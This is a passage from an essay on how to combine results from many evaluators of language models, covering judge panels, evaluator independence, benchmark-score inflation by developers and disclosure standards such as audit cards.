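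Some evidence also suggests that pooling different tests measures something real. Hardy and colleagues compared their pooled estimates with four benchmarks they had left out. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order) was 0.79, against 0.46 for a plain average of scores. However, each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and the two methods' margins of error overlapped on all four benchmarks. Capability is also easier to pool than behaviour, because a model that is good at one task tends to be good at others, while different behaviours may not be correlated. In the audit of 21 open-weight models, for instance, refusing harmless requests had almost no correlation with giving unsafe answers.

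Grouping evaluators only partly answers the objection, because an analyst has to choose the groups. Narrow groups may contain only one evaluator each, which leaves no results to pool. An analyst who splits a group after seeing the results can also hide a disagreement by separating the evaluators who disagree, so it is better to fix the groups in advance. Some differences are disputes about definitions, such as whether hostility to Zionism counts as antisemitism, and averaging cannot settle these.

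### A good test among poor ones

A panel of judges can also be less accurate than the best single judge. In Kohli's study, the best judge was right on 84.2 percent of items in one dataset and the panel on 77.7 percent. The figures were 91.2 and 88.7 percent in a second dataset, and the two were level in a third. Giving more weight to accurate judges hardly helped. Across these datasets and a further test, the stable weighting methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

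Nobody could have picked the best evaluator without the human labels. The best was Alibaba's Qwen3 32B in one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. Rankings of political slant have no agreed labels, so readers who choose an evaluator themselves will often pick the one whose results they like, and pooling removes that choice.

If a result has a fault that anyone can check, such as the evaluator testing the wrong version of a model or using a keyword list that misses most refusals, the analyst should correct or drop it, preferably under rules written before seeing the scores. The analyst can then rerun the calculation, leaving out each evaluator in turn, to see whether the answer depends on one of them. This does not show whether that evaluator is right.

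A mediocre evaluator with an unusual method may add more to a pool than another good one of the usual kind. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with judges whose errors overlapped less. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy, yet the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate, and the measure of variety rose by 25 to 56 percent. The gains in accuracy are small, and finding the replacements required human labels.

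### Evaluators that copy each other or depend on companies

When evaluators disclose what they borrowed, the analyst can add a term to the statistical model for each shared question list, prompt or judge. The 2025 survey, the Post's test and the critic's re-run would then count as three partly overlapping results rather than independent ones. This method fails if evaluators leave out what they borrowed.

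An evaluator's dependence on the companies it rates is a harder problem, because it pushes scores in one direction. Dave and colleagues simulated an evaluator that charges developers for each submission, publishes only their best result and gives paying customers early access to new tests. The gap between published scores and users' satisfaction widened slightly in both of two runs with language models playing the organisations. Two runs are weak evidence, and their results on market concentration went in the opposite direction from those of 30 rule-based runs. But the effect of publishing only the best result can be calculated directly. The best of ten attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above a model's true level, so if chance variation has a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer would gain about 3 points by submitting the same model ten times. Developers do use such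 opportunities, as when Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before it released Llama 4.

Competition might correct inflated scores, since a rival evaluator could publish lower ones. The simulation contains only one evaluator, so it can't test this or whether evaluators would copy each other. If several evaluators all rely on companies for access or money, pooling their results will make the combined scores more precise without removing the bias they share.

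In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) propose a protocol that grades the independence of AI agent audits from 0 to 3 on each of three criteria: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard the evidence would be to falsify. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. A company testing its own model could get at most 1 for control, whoever does the labelling. Using a judge from the same model family would also count against it on shared components.

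Shared components are graded because adding more evaluators cannot make up for them. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, auditors who share a blind spot with the audited system all miss the same faults, no matter how many auditors there are. A human labeller shares none of these components, though people and models may still find the same cases difficult.

The grades are a limited guide to pooling. Ghanem and Al-Bander themselves say that a high grade for a badly designed audit gives only "well-attested irrelevance". The control grade covers only ties to the audited company, so a campaign group that wants that company to score badly could get a high grade because someone else funds it. An analyst could use the grades to decide which tests to admit, or to check whether the pooled result changes when the least independent tests are left out, but there is no good case for using them as weights.

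### What evaluators would need to share

Most of the calculations above need material that evaluators rarely publish together.

| What the evaluator shares | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Full prompts, including any system prompt | Repeat the test and spot borrowed instructions |
| Every raw answer | Relabel the answers, calculate sampling errors and compare models question by question |
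| Dates, exact model versions, settings and access route | Match models across tests |
| Results on a common core of items and models | Link evaluators and estimate their house effects |
| Results for at least two wording forms | Separate the effect of wording from the rest of the house effect |
| A human-labelled sample of answers from every model | Estimate the judge's error rates for each model |

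The first three take little work to provide because the evaluator already has them. A common core also takes little work. Asking three frozen open-weight models thirty items in two wordings, five times each, produces 900 answers, about a fifth of what Trakkr collects for one edition of its index. Human labels cost the most.

If all evaluators used only the common core items, they would share any fault in those items, and ρ would rise. Evaluators therefore need to keep most of their own questions and use the core only as a link. Companies might also train their models on published core items, which is a reason to keep some items secret. In Dave and colleagues' main simulation, making every test private narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but widened it on the other three, where the hidden scoring happened to reward skills the models were already strong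 in. Secret core items should therefore cover the same topics in the same proportions as the public ones.

Polling has had disclosure rules for decades. The code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for American pollsters, requires members to say who paid for a poll and who conducted it. They must also disclose the exact question wording, dates, sample size, interviewing method and weighting. Most of these have an obvious counterpart in a test of language models. But the rules do not require pollsters to ask the same questions. Smith could compare survey organisations in 1978 because they happened to share some questions.

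*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard description to accompany an AI evaluation. The description covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Auditors also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, using a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the auditors tested, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. None of the reports included information on when its results would go out of date.

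An audit card would cover money and conflicts of interest, which have no row in the table above. But each card describes one evaluation, and two evaluators could complete their cards perfectly without having tested any of the same models. Staufer and colleagues also concede that the extra reporting could burden small organisations and that readers may be unable to verify a card's contents. Published prompts and raw answers help with verification, because a sceptic can resend a sample of the prompts and compare the replies, as long as the model version is still available.
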